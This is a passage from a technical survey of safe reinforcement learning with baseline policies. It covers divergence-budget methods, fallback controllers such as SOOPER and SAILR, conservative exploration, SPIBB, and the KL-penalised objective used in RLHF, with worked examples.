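A designer who knows only the baseline's average cost can rule out some budgets as too small but can't be sure that any particular budget is enough. In the single-decision problem, by Pinsker's inequality, the budget must be at least twice the square of the excess cost. For p = 0.5 this lower bound is 0.32 nats, close to the true value, but for p = 0.99 it is 1.58 nats, less than half of what the learner needs.

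### When no policy meets both limits

Suppose the baseline takes the risk half the time and the divergence budget is 0.2 nats. The lowest risk the learner can reach within that budget is 19.5%, almost twice the cost limit. If the risky action earns more reward, the outcome depends on how the algorithm enforces the two limits:

| Method | Learner's risk | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on divergence, hard limit on cost | 10% | 0.37 |
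| Learned multipliers on both | 17% | 0.24 |
| Projections in sequence, cost last | 10% | 0.37 |
| Projections in sequence, divergence last | 19.5% | 0.20 |
| Both corrections added, as in SPACE | 14.5% | 0.28 |

The table omits algorithms that treat both limits as hard constraints, because no policy satisfies both. These algorithms need a fallback rule, such as CPO's step that only reduces cost, and their results depend on that rule.

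A penalty on divergence avoids the contradiction, since the learner can always diverge further by accepting a larger penalty. But if cost also has a fixed penalty, the right weight for it depends on the baseline. Suppose the risky action earns one extra point and each nat of divergence subtracts one point. If the baseline takes the risky action half the time, a penalty of 3.2 points per unit of cost reduces the learner's rate to 10%. With the same penalty, the learner still takes the risky action 50% of the time if the baseline's rate is 90%, and 92% of the time if the baseline's rate is 99%.

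At least one limit is always broken here, so learned multipliers keep increasing the penalties until they outweigh the reward. With equal learning rates, the learner settles on a compromise that breaks both limits.

When exact projections are applied in sequence, the last one takes priority. SPACE adds its two corrections together, so neither takes priority, and in this example they push the policy in opposite directions. Without the reward step, the policy settles where they cancel, at a risk of 14.5%. SPACE's rule for enlarging the budget is meant to end such conflicts, but until it does, the learner can stay over both limits.

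### SPACE with different baselines

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on the gather and circle tasks with two kinds of baseline, one with almost no cost and one with high reward but a cost over the limit. They trained both baselines with a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm. SPACE's final policies met the cost limit with either baseline.

The high-reward baseline helped more early in training, when the learner could gain reward quickly by imitating it, but the near-zero-cost baseline led to faster gains later. Yang and colleagues explain that a learner guided by a very cautious baseline starts well inside the feasible set and can therefore exploit the baseline safely.

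The benefit also depended on whether the untrained learner already met the cost limit. In the point tasks, it exceeded the limit, and the cautious baseline quickly brought it within the limit. In the ant tasks, the untrained learner was already within the limit. The high-reward baseline sped up learning in the ant gather task, at around update 200 of 1,500. But in both ant tasks the final reward was the same with either baseline, because the growing budget let the learner move away from the baseline.

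In the traffic grid, the cost limit is zero and the baseline slightly exceeded it. Staying near the baseline still helped SPACE's learner meet the limit sooner. A baseline that breaks the limit can therefore make a learner safer if the learner would otherwise start out even less safe.

The human driver's policy in the car race, which earned a reward of only about 5, was also useful mainly at the start. The learner's divergence from it fell at first and later rose, which suggests that the learner used it as an early guide and then improved beyond it. With a fixed penalty weight, the learner kept moving closer to the driver's policy, which hurt its reward. With the fading penalties, the divergence stayed high throughout, so the learner probably got little guidance from the driver.

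Yang and colleagues call the violations during learning a deficiency of SPACE, but argue that any learning system has to try various actions to find a policy that satisfies the constraints. That claim is too general, since methods that start from a safe baseline can avoid many of these trials, but it is fair for a learner whose only guide is an unsafe baseline. They add that an agent with no violations in training could still fail badly if its environment changed later. They also leave open how to identify the unsafe parts of a baseline. SPACE does not identify them, because its divergence budget applies equally to departures from the baseline's good and bad behavior.

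### Correcting an unsafe policy with a second agent

A designer who already has a capable but unsafe policy may only want to remove its dangerous behaviour. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, do this with two agents. The baseline agent maximises reward and ignores safety. The safe agent solves

minimise D(π_S ‖ π_B) subject to a safety constraint,

where D measures its distance from the baseline. There is no divergence budget to set, because the algorithm finds the smallest distance by itself. In the single-decision problem, if D were the KL divergence, the safe agent would take the risk 10% of the time and diverge by 0.37 nats from a baseline that takes it half the time.

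Both agents' policies are deterministic, so the KL divergence between them would be infinite whenever their actions differed. The method instead uses the squared difference between their actions. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the safety constraint. It starts at zero and rises slowly, so that the safe agent first copies the baseline's skills and then corrects its dangerous actions.

The method requires data only on whether each step was safe, not on how much harm it did. The researchers define a policy as safe enough if the probability of an unsafe action is at most 5% at every step. The algorithm's constraint is weaker because it averages safety over recorded states, so a policy could satisfy it while being dangerous at a few steps.

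In the first test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run along an avenue without crossing its edges or exceeding 1.5 metres per second. Both agents learned from scratch. The baseline agent ended up breaking the rules at almost all of the 500 steps in a run, while the safe agent averaged fewer than two violations per run.

| Method | Reward after 1 million steps | Final reward | Final violations per run | Steps needed |
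|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe correction | 898 | 898 | 1.77 | 0.5 million |
| CPO | 550 | 915 | 2.65 | 10 million |
| Best method with a learned multiplier | 571 | 944 | 2.71 | 10 million |

The 5% requirement would allow 25 unsafe steps per run, so all three methods were much safer than they had to be. The main advantage of safe correction was speed, but it earned about 5% less reward than the best competitor. The researchers expected some loss, because staying close to the baseline is not the same as maximising reward within the constraint.

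In the second test, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target with an obstacle in the way. The baseline policy, which was already trained and kept fixed, pushed the cube straight into the obstacle. The corrected policy moved the cube around it and succeeded about 80% of the time. The same baseline with a safety filter, which adjusted each action just before the arm carried it out, succeeded about 50% of the time. CPO's success rate stayed below 30% when it was initialised with a copy of the baseline, and it never succeeded without one. Each result comes from three runs.

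The safe agent's objective doesn't include the task reward. If stopping just short of the obstacle were the safe behaviour closest to the baseline's, the agent's objective wouldn't lead it to go around. The method therefore assumes that a safe solution needs only small changes to the baseline, which was true of the arm but may not be in general.

Training is also unsafe. At each step, a coin toss decides which of the two policies controls the robot, so that the agents share a wide range of experience. An unsafe baseline thus acts half the time, even if it is fixed. The researchers acknowledge that they aim to learn a safe policy rather than to keep training safe. A physical robot would have to be trained where collisions do no harm.

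### Fine-tuning a policy learned from recordings

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on recorded data with reward and cost labels, so training causes no violations. But the data restricts how good the policy can get, and the policy's true cost may exceed the cost limit. Further training in the live environment could correct both problems.

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning an offline policy directly often fails. In one task, a ball earns reward for moving around a circle, with a cost limit of 20. The offline policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates of direct fine-tuning, its reward had fallen to 55 and its cost to zero.

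The first of their two reasons concerns the critics, the networks that estimate each action's future reward and future cost. Offline training deliberately raises the estimated cost of actions missing from the data. Since most recorded steps have zero cost, the cost critic's estimates are near zero for familiar actions and high for unfamiliar ones, which discourages the learner from trying anything new.

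The Lagrange multiplier from offline training can also be useless online. For the ball task, one offline algorithm produced a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. A multiplier that is far too large stops the learner from exploring, but starting from zero lets the learner break the cost limit until the multiplier grows large enough.

Their method, Marvel, retrains the critics before live training begins. It keeps the offline policy fixed and re-estimates its future reward and cost from the same recordings, without raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. It also adds a small bonus to both estimates where the policy is uncertain. For starting points taken from the ball task's recordings, this raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual future cost from 0.17 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For random starting points, it rose from −0.25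 to only 0.36, so the estimates are much less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the remaining error. One term shrinks by a factor of γ with each round of re-estimation, and the other depends on the amount of data. The bound assumes that the offline policy visits each state-action pair at most a fixed number of times as often as the recorded behaviour does, which is another cap on a probability ratio.

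During live training, Marvel sets the multiplier to

λ = max( 0, K_P e + I + K_D d ),

where e is the current excess cost, I is a running total of past excesses multiplied by a gain K_I, and d is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The ordinary update rule has only the running total. In the earlier example of overshooting, with a limit of 5, successive values of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a gain of 0.1, that rule gives multipliers of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Adding the term for the current excess, with K_P also at 0.1 and no smoothing, gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so the pressure starts higher and is already easing when the cost reaches the limit. Marvel also raises K_P and K_I when the average cost is over the limit and lowers them when it is under.

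The table gives reward and cost in six tasks with a limit of 20, averaged over five runs. "Early" means after a fifth of the updates.

| Task | Offline policy | Marvel, early | Marvel, final | Direct fine-tuning, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 166 / 11.0 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 | 177 / 18.5 |
| Ball, run | 262 / 3.0 | 276 / 5.8 | 307 / 5.5 | 132 / 23.0 |
| Car, circle | 265 / 14.0 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 | 142 / 24.1 |
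| Car, run | 544 / 72.0 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 | 391 / 16.9 |
| Ant, circle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| Cheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 | 974 / 15.4 |

In two tasks, "car, run" and "ant, circle", the offline policy was well over the cost limit. Marvel brought the cost down in both without losing reward. Direct fine-tuning also met the limit, but with much less reward. It also used Marvel's multiplier rule, so most of the difference in reward comes from the critics.

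Training from scratch earned slightly more reward than Marvel on "ball, run", and another method that reuses the offline policy ended with more reward than Marvel on "ant, circle". Both methods stayed within the cost limit.

Fine-tuning can also make a safe policy temporarily unsafe. When Chen and colleagues used a different offline algorithm for "car, run", the offline policy had a cost of 17, but a fifth of the way through Marvel's fine-tuning the cost was 60, three times the limit. It fell to 19.2 by the end. They acknowledge that the cost may spike early because the corrected critics encourage exploration.

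Marvel requires the cost of every step, both in the recordings and during live training. The learner starts from the offline policy, but Marvel has no divergence budget, so nothing keeps the learner near that policy later.

### Inferring cost from bad examples

Sometimes nobody has recorded any costs, but people can still recognise bad behaviour. In the car race, an observer could pick out the laps with far too much braking without marking each use of the brake. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) trains a policy from such examples, with no reward or cost labels and no live interaction.

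Their method, also called OSIL, uses two sets of recordings. The larger one contains trajectories with high reward and all levels of cost. The smaller one contains "non-preferred" trajectories, which have high reward but break the constraints badly. A network learns to give each step a cost between 0 and 1 so that non-preferred trajectories have higher totals. For a non-preferred trajectory N and a trajectory U from the larger set, with predicted total costs C(N) and C(U), the model's probability that N is the worse one is

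e^C(N) / ( e^C(N) + e^C(U) ).

If the predicted totals are 3 and 1, this is 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1. Some trajectories in the larger set are just as bad as the non-preferred ones, so a few of these comparisons are wrong. Burnwal and colleagues found that these errors did little harm, probably because the larger set is less costly on average. A second training term makes the network represent steps from the same short stretch of a trajectory similarly, which led to safer policies.

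The policy then imitates the larger set while a penalty steers it away from actions with high predicted future cost. This is close to safe correction, since the recorded behaviour serves as an unsafe baseline and the learner stays as near to it as safety allows. Imitation, however, minimises the KL divergence in the opposite, mode-covering order, KL(baseline ‖ learner). This pulls the learner towards the baseline's dangerous actions as well as its good ones, and the cost penalty has to overcome the pull towards the dangerous ones.

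The weight of the penalty rises when the learner's actions have a higher predicted future cost than the recorded ones. If the difference averages 1, the weight is about 2.7 times its standard value. Burnwal and colleagues include a cost limit in their problem statement, but the limit does not appear in the formula for this weight or in the training loss. The predicted costs also have no natural units, because the training comparisons depend only on differences between totals. A designer can therefore use OSIL to make a policy safer, but not to enforce a specific limit, such as braking at most five times.

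They tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid, with five runs each. Plain imitation of the larger set gave high reward and high cost. OSIL kept the reward high and was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competing method on their combined measure. Its costs were close to those of a comparison policy with access to the true reward and cost labels.

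On one navigation task, OSIL's performance gradually worsened as the number of non-preferred trajectories was cut from 50 to 5, since a handful of examples can't cover every way of being unsafe, but it still did better than competing methods. The OSIL paper lists the need for many high-reward trajectories as the method's main limitation. This requirement would rule out using the human driver's recordings from the car race, which show little worth imitating.

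### Lowering the cost limit gradually

A learner that starts from a copy of an unsafe baseline exceeds the cost limit from its first update. Using the multiplier to remove the whole excess at once may make it rise sharply and then overshoot. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin with a looser limit and tighten it over time. They designed this for unsafe policies early in ordinary training, but it could also suit a learner that starts from an unsafe baseline.

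If the cost at the start is J₀ and is neither rising nor falling, the temporary limit after t updates is

r(t) = h_C + ( J₀ − h_C )( 1 + ct ) e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. Suppose a copied driver uses the brake 25 times per race, the final limit is 5, and c is 0.1. The temporary limit starts at 25 and falls to 19.7 after 10 updates, 13.1 after 20 and 5.8 after 50.

Added up over all updates, the schedule permits an excess over the final limit of about 2(J₀ − h_C)/c, or 400 in this example. With ten races per update, that is about 4,000 extra uses of the brake. Doubling c halves this number but gives the learner less time to adapt. Such a schedule may be acceptable in a simulator, but not where each violation does real damage.

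The rest of the method comes from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering. An estimator tracks how disturbances other than the multiplier, such as random noise or shifts in the policy, are changing the cost, and the multiplier compensates for them. In the printed model, the multiplier raises the cost instead of lowering it, but the final update rule has the right sign. The theory gives a minimum setting for the estimator that guarantees stability, but calculating it requires knowing how strongly the disturbances depend on the cost, which is rarely possible in reinforcement learning.

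On tasks from the OmniSafe library, the researchers report up to 74% fewer violations, with the size of violations down by 89% and average cost down by 67%. The method permits early violations, but it avoids the repeated swings over the limit that a slow multiplier causes, so it can still have fewer violations in total. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't measure the effect of the schedule alone. The schedule needs only the current policy's average total cost and its trend.

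A temporary limit would also delay the conflict between cost and divergence. SPACE uses the final cost limit from the first update, so a small initial budget may leave it with no feasible policy near the baseline. In the single-decision problem, with a baseline that takes the risk half the time, the smallest workable budget is 0.02 nats at a temporary limit of 0.4, 0.08 at 0.3, and 0.19 at 0.2. A designer could enlarge the budget as the cost limit tightens, so that some policy always meets both, but the learner would still need 0.37 nats at the final limit of 0.1.

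## Using a safe baseline as a fallback during exploration

Some baselines earn little reward but are reliably safe. The learner can then diverge from the baseline by any amount, as long as the baseline can still take over in time to keep the system safe. Methods that use this fallback limit when the learner may act, rather than how far its policy may diverge.

A safe baseline must take over early enough to prevent harm. A cautious driver who never crashes when starting from rest may well crash if handed the wheel at high speed just before a bend. SaGui's guide takes over only after the student has incurred a cost, which is too late if that cost is a collision. Taking over earlier requires predicting how the baseline would perform from the learner's current state, which the baseline might never have reached by itself.

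### How SOOPER hands over control

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, makes this prediction with a learned dynamics model, which predicts how the state changes after each action. The model consists of several neural networks. The average of their outputs is the predicted next state, and their disagreement σ(s, a) indicates how uncertain that prediction is.

With this model, SOOPER estimates Q(s, a), the total future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and the baseline acts from then on. To be pessimistic, the estimate should be the highest cost under any dynamics consistent with the data. Finding that worst case is intractable, so SOOPER instead adds a penalty to the cost of every simulated step:

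C(s, a) + λσ(s, a).

Wendl and colleagues derive a value of λ that makes the estimate an upper bound on the true cost, but this value can be very large. For example, with γ = 0.99, four state variables and a cost of at most 1 per step, even an uncertainty one hundredth the size of the random noise in the dynamics adds about 3 to the cost of each step.

At each step t, the learner proposes an action a_t, and SOOPER carries it out only if

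C₀ + γC₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹C_{t−1} + γᵗQ(s_t, a_t) < h_C.

The baseline chooses the action when the learner's choice would push the expected total over the limit. Suppose the limit is five uses of the brake, without discounting, and the car has braked three times. If the learner's next action is estimated to lead to 1.6 more uses, the expected total is 4.6 and the learner keeps control. If that action would take the car into a bend too fast and raise the estimate to 2.2, the expected total is 5.2 and the baseline takes over.

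The learner trains on simulated episodes in the same model, where its mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over. The learner's final reward is a low estimate of what the baseline would earn from that point on, so it learns to avoid a takeover only when it can earn more by itself. Because these episodes have no separate cost limit, any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the learner, without multipliers or projections.

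The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states shrink the penalty λσ, so the switching rule later permits actions it used to block.

### SOOPER's guarantees and their assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that reward, cost and dynamics change smoothly at known rates, and that the model's error bars contain the true dynamics. The baseline must meet the cost limit under all dynamics that seem plausible at the outset. From every state, its expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best feasible policy. This last condition is demanding because it includes states the baseline has never visited. For example, a careful driver with no experience of high speeds may brake more in a fast bend than an expert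 would.

Even under these assumptions, the printed rule seems to let the average number of brakings exceed the limit when outcomes are random. Suppose the limit is 5, the car has not braked yet, and the learner proposes a shortcut. Half the time the car comes out cleanly and the baseline could finish without braking, and half the time the baseline would have to brake nine times. The average is 4.5, so the rule permits the shortcut. After a clean exit the count is still zero, so the learner may then brake four times. If it does, the average over both outcomes is 6.5.

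The gap arises because the rule counts costs that have occurred but not risks that happened to turn out well. One repair would be to add up the cost advantage of each action the learner takes, which is 4.5 for the shortcut, and to stop the learner before the total exceeds the difference between the cost limit and the baseline's expected cost. The expected cost would then stay within the limit, by the performance difference lemma. The gap should be small when the dynamics are nearly deterministic.

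A second theorem bounds regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with always using the best feasible policy. The bound grows with √N, multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn. If that factor grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode goes to zero. Some earlier methods at first explored without regard to reward, so their guarantees covered only the final policy.

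### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using baselines trained under slightly wrong dynamics. They compared it with SAILR, an earlier fallback method, and with two general methods for constrained problems, one based on a learned multiplier. Every method started from the same baseline. SOOPER's average cost over 128 episodes stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. It also stayed within the limit when its baseline was learned from two million recorded steps, and on a pole-balancing task with camera images as input.

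SOOPER trained a physical remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car's controls update 60 times per second, with delays in both sensing and steering. The baseline policy came from a simulator and took a cautious route. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward and met the cost constraint throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, although it covers only one car and one course.

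*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, argues that methods like SOOPER are often too conservative and need careful tuning of the exploration bonus. Its method instead randomly samples a set of plausible dynamics and requires the policy to meet the cost constraint under each one. The learner must seek new information only when the policy with the highest predicted reward would not gather enough by itself.

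### SAILR and the cost advantage

SAILR limits the extra risk of each action instead of the total cost of an episode. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, define safety as a low probability of ever entering an unsafe state, such as a fall for a walking robot. Entering one has a cost of 1 and the agent can't leave, so the expected cost is a discounted probability of failure. The baseline takes over whenever

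A_C(s, a) > η,

where A_C is the cost advantage of the learner's action over the baseline and η is a small threshold.

The performance difference lemma implies that the combined policy's failure probability exceeds the baseline's by at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.0001 limits the increase to one percentage point, but at η = 0.01 the limit is 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

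Using the advantage avoids pointless takeovers. If the car is already skidding and the baseline would crash too, a rule based on total predicted cost would keep giving the baseline control. SAILR leaves the learner in control because the learner's action is no worse than the baseline's. But SAILR can also block useful actions whose risk is tolerable. Suppose the baseline fails 0.1% of the time and the designer tolerates 1%. To guarantee this limit with γ = 0.99, SAILR needs a threshold of 0.00009, so it blocks a single shortcut that adds 0.5% risk. SOOPER's rule could permit the shortcut, since the total risk would be 0.6%.

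When the baseline takes over during SAILR's training, the learner's episode ends with a reward of −1, regardless of what the baseline would have earned afterward. The best policy for this modified problem never triggers a takeover, so the learner can eventually run without the baseline. SOOPER's guarantees, however, apply only while the baseline remains available.

The agent may lose reward if the best policy would itself trigger takeovers. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Wagener and colleagues bound this loss by 2P/(1 − γ), plus any error in solving the modified problem, where P is the probability that the best policy triggers a takeover. For γ = 0.99 and P = 5%, the first term is 10, out of a maximum total reward of 100. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's guarantee of good performance relies on takeovers becoming rare but gives no formal conditions to ensure that they do.

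Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot and a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods that solve the constrained problem directly, including CPO, and earned a similar reward afterwards.

One version used a simple takeover rule for the half-cheetah, based on the predicted height of one part of its body after the next action. It had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the fallback was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule blocked every action in some states, so the learner could not learn which ones were safe. Training without violations may therefore reflect the fallback's safety rather than the learner's.

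### Recovery policies on robot arms

A fallback policy doesn't need to be able to do the task. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a robot arm a separate recovery policy trained only to escape near-failures. Their method, FARL, also uses demonstrations of success, recovery and failure to train a task policy and a model that predicts failures. During live training, the model simulates the next few steps under the task policy. If the predicted risk is too high, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

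The FARL experiments used a real robot arm that had to push a fragile object past a wall, push an object around a moving obstacle, or kick a ball without sending it out of bounds. In 50 training episodes per task, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures requiring human help than the same fine-tuning method without recovery. Collecting the demonstrations took a person 30 to 60 minutes per task.

Li and colleagues also report an 11.3% performance improvement, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting policy. By the same measure, fine-tuning without recovery gained about 15%, although it started from lower returns. The robot results therefore support the safety claim much better than the performance claim.

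On four simulated tasks, FARL still averaged between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes during a million training steps, about 44% fewer than without recovery. Predicting several steps ahead helped most on the task with a rolling ball, where replacing the model with a network that directly estimates long-term risk nearly doubled failures, from 879 to 1,687.

FARL's theorem concerns improvement in reward and does not bound the number of failures. It assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe action with probability at least 1 − ε in every state, and that safe actions also lead to more reward on average.

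### Earning an allowance for exploration

Conservative exploration applies the same idea across many episodes, but protects reward instead of limiting cost. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) require that, with high probability, the learner's expected total reward stays above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned by the same time, throughout learning.

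If the baseline earns 10 per episode and α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 9. Each baseline episode therefore adds 1 to an allowance, and nine of them pay for one episode that earns nothing. Before trying a new policy, the algorithm has to allow for the lowest reward consistent with its data:

| Policy used in the episode | Lowest plausible reward | Change in allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | +1 |
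| New policy, no useful data | 0 | −9 |
| New policy, some data | 6 | −3 |
| New policy, plenty of data | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The CUCRL2 algorithm picks the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable dynamics and rewards consistent with the data. It then evaluates that policy under the least favourable ones, and runs the baseline policy instead if the allowance is too small. Data from baseline runs also improve its estimates.

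In tasks that never restart, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the allowance immediately. For example, a shop that has experimented with its ordering may be left with a full warehouse, and its usual ordering policy will do worse than normal until the stock is gone. CUCRL2 accounts for these after-effects when it checks the condition, so its bound on the time spent running the baseline grows with the square root of the total time. In tasks with separate episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

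Garcelon and colleagues prove that regret over T steps grows at the same √T rate with the constraint as without it. In a simulated inventory problem, where the baseline earned 6% less than the best policy, CUCRL2 met the condition in all 100 runs, while the unconstrained version often broke it early on. With smaller values of α, CUCRL2 ran only the baseline for longer at the start.

An allowance on total reward gives little protection against disasters. After 900 baseline episodes, the learner in the example could go 100 episodes in a row with no reward and still be within the allowance, even if each ended in a crash. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by requiring the expected reward in every episode to be not much lower than the baseline's.

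The constraint also applies only during learning. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that a CMDP instead restricts which final policy counts as optimal.

### Learning without exceeding the cost limit

A similar approach can enforce a cost limit h_C in every episode. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies problems with a finite number of states S and actions A, and episodes of H steps. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a baseline whose expected cost c₀ is known and strictly below h_C.

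At first OptPess-LP runs only the baseline. Once the data show that the baseline's cost is below the midpoint of c₀ and h_C, even on a pessimistic estimate, the algorithm considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within h_C. It runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit, and that over K episodes the main term of the regret is of the order of

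( H³ / (h_C − c₀) ) · √( S³AK ),

apart from logarithmic factors. The safety margin h_C − c₀ is in the denominator, so a baseline close to the limit makes learning slower. With a limit of 5, lowering the baseline's cost from 4.9 to 4 makes this term ten times smaller.

The further the baseline's cost is below the limit, the more often a new policy can run. Suppose the limit on average cost is 5 and a promising new policy has a pessimistic cost estimate of 7. If the baseline's cost is 4, the agent can choose between the two policies at random at the start of each episode, running the new one a third of the time, and keep the average at 5. If the baseline's cost is 4.9, the new policy can run in only about 5% of episodes, so data about it accumulate slowly.

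The theorem describes how regret grows, but the algorithm is far too cautious for ordinary use. In a small problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the pessimistic estimate still adds 1.6 to a cost that can't exceed 1 after 100,000 visits to the same state and action. The estimated total for ten steps is then above 16. The largest possible limit is 10, so OptPess-LP would run the baseline in all 100,000 episodes.

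DOPE, which Archana Bura and colleagues published in 2022, also combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Wendl and colleagues say it guarantees both safety and optimality for small problems of this kind. They group it with methods that first explore to enlarge the set of policies certified as safe, and only then look for reward.

Liu and colleagues also consider the case where a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, starts with a tighter cost limit and gradually relaxes it. This keeps the total violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. However, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it in this total, so a single episode can still be very unsafe.

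### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Sometimes the agent can't explore at all and has only data recorded from the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes SPIBB for this case. In each state, SPIBB decides separately for each action whether to fall back on the baseline, based on how often that action appears in the data for that state. Actions that appear fewer than N times keep the baseline's probability, and the remaining probability goes to the best of the well-sampled actions.

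Suppose at a certain bend the baseline brakes with probability 0.5, coasts with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.2. The recordings contain many examples of braking and coasting but only three of accelerating. If coasting looks better than braking, SPIBB coasts with probability 0.8 and still accelerates with probability 0.2, however good or bad those three examples were.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's reward is at most ζ below the baseline's. The value of ζ is an error term minus the improvement that the data predict, and the error term is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the visit threshold. A higher threshold strengthens the guarantee but leaves less room to improve. In a grid of 25 squares with four actions, γ = 0.95, and total rewards between −1 and 1, an error term of 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million visits.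 *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments, which is too low for the bound to be meaningful in practice.

SPIBB nevertheless beat existing methods in experiments, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues repeated each test on 100,000 random datasets. A looser variant may reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it, so it could stop accelerating at the bend. This variant has no safety theorem, yet it was even safer in the experiments. Soft baseline bootstrapping replaces the fixed threshold with a limit on the policy's divergence from the baseline, which is tighter where the data are more uncertain.

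Like conservative exploration, SPIBB protects only the reward. In 2021, Harsh Satija and colleagues extended the method to several objectives and required the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each. If one objective is to keep cost low, the new policy can't brake more than the baseline to gain speed, apart from the small error that the guarantee allows.

### If the baseline turns out to be unsafe

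If a designer wrongly believes that a baseline is safe because it has caused no trouble so far, SOOPER's switching rule can make the agent run the unsafe policy repeatedly. For example, if the baseline's true cost is 8 and the limit is 5, the predicted cost of handing control to the baseline rises to about 8 as the model becomes more accurate. The rule then gives the baseline control at almost every step, even if the learner has found a safer policy.

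OptPess-LP has the same problem. Suppose the designer believes that the baseline's cost is 3 and the limit is 5, so the algorithm leaves the baseline only when the pessimistic estimate falls below 4:

| Baseline's true cost | Behaviour of OptPess-LP | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Leaves the baseline once it has enough data | No violations |
| 4.5 | Always runs the baseline | No violations, but no improvement |
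| 6 | Always runs the baseline | Every episode exceeds the limit |

SAILR's guarantee weakens more gradually because it is relative to the baseline's actual risk. A baseline that fails 20% of the time instead of 1% raises the bound by 19 percentage points. Errors in the estimated cost advantage matter more, since with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the estimated failure probabilities can add about 20 percentage points to the bound.

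The danger in conservative exploration is underestimating the baseline's reward. If the baseline earns 10 but the designer believes it earns 8, a policy that earns 7.5 appears to add to the allowance, although it falls short of the required 9. SPIBB doesn't need the baseline's reward, but it does need the baseline's action probabilities. If these weren't recorded, they must be estimated from the data, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for that case. Whether those probabilities are known or estimated, SPIBB keeps the baseline's rarely recorded actions, including any dangerous ones.

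Testing the baseline beforehand helps, but ruling out rare failures takes many runs. Even 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The runs also need to start from the kinds of states in which the learner would hand over control, because a baseline that is safe from its usual starting states may not be safe from these.

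## Reference models in the training of language models

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and an episode ends at the end of the answer. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text and then usually train it further on rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. The language model as it was before reinforcement learning often serves as the baseline policy, called the reference model. It writes fluently but may give false or dangerous answers.

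### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a prompt x, the standard objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

where y is an answer drawn from the learner π, r is the reward model's score, and β is the penalty weight that earlier sections called λ. The divergence is between distributions over whole answers, so it adds up over tokens.

The best policy has the form given earlier for a single decision, with a whole answer as the action:

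π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms, which gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r makes the reference model cancel, and the objective becomes

β ln Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on the learner. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

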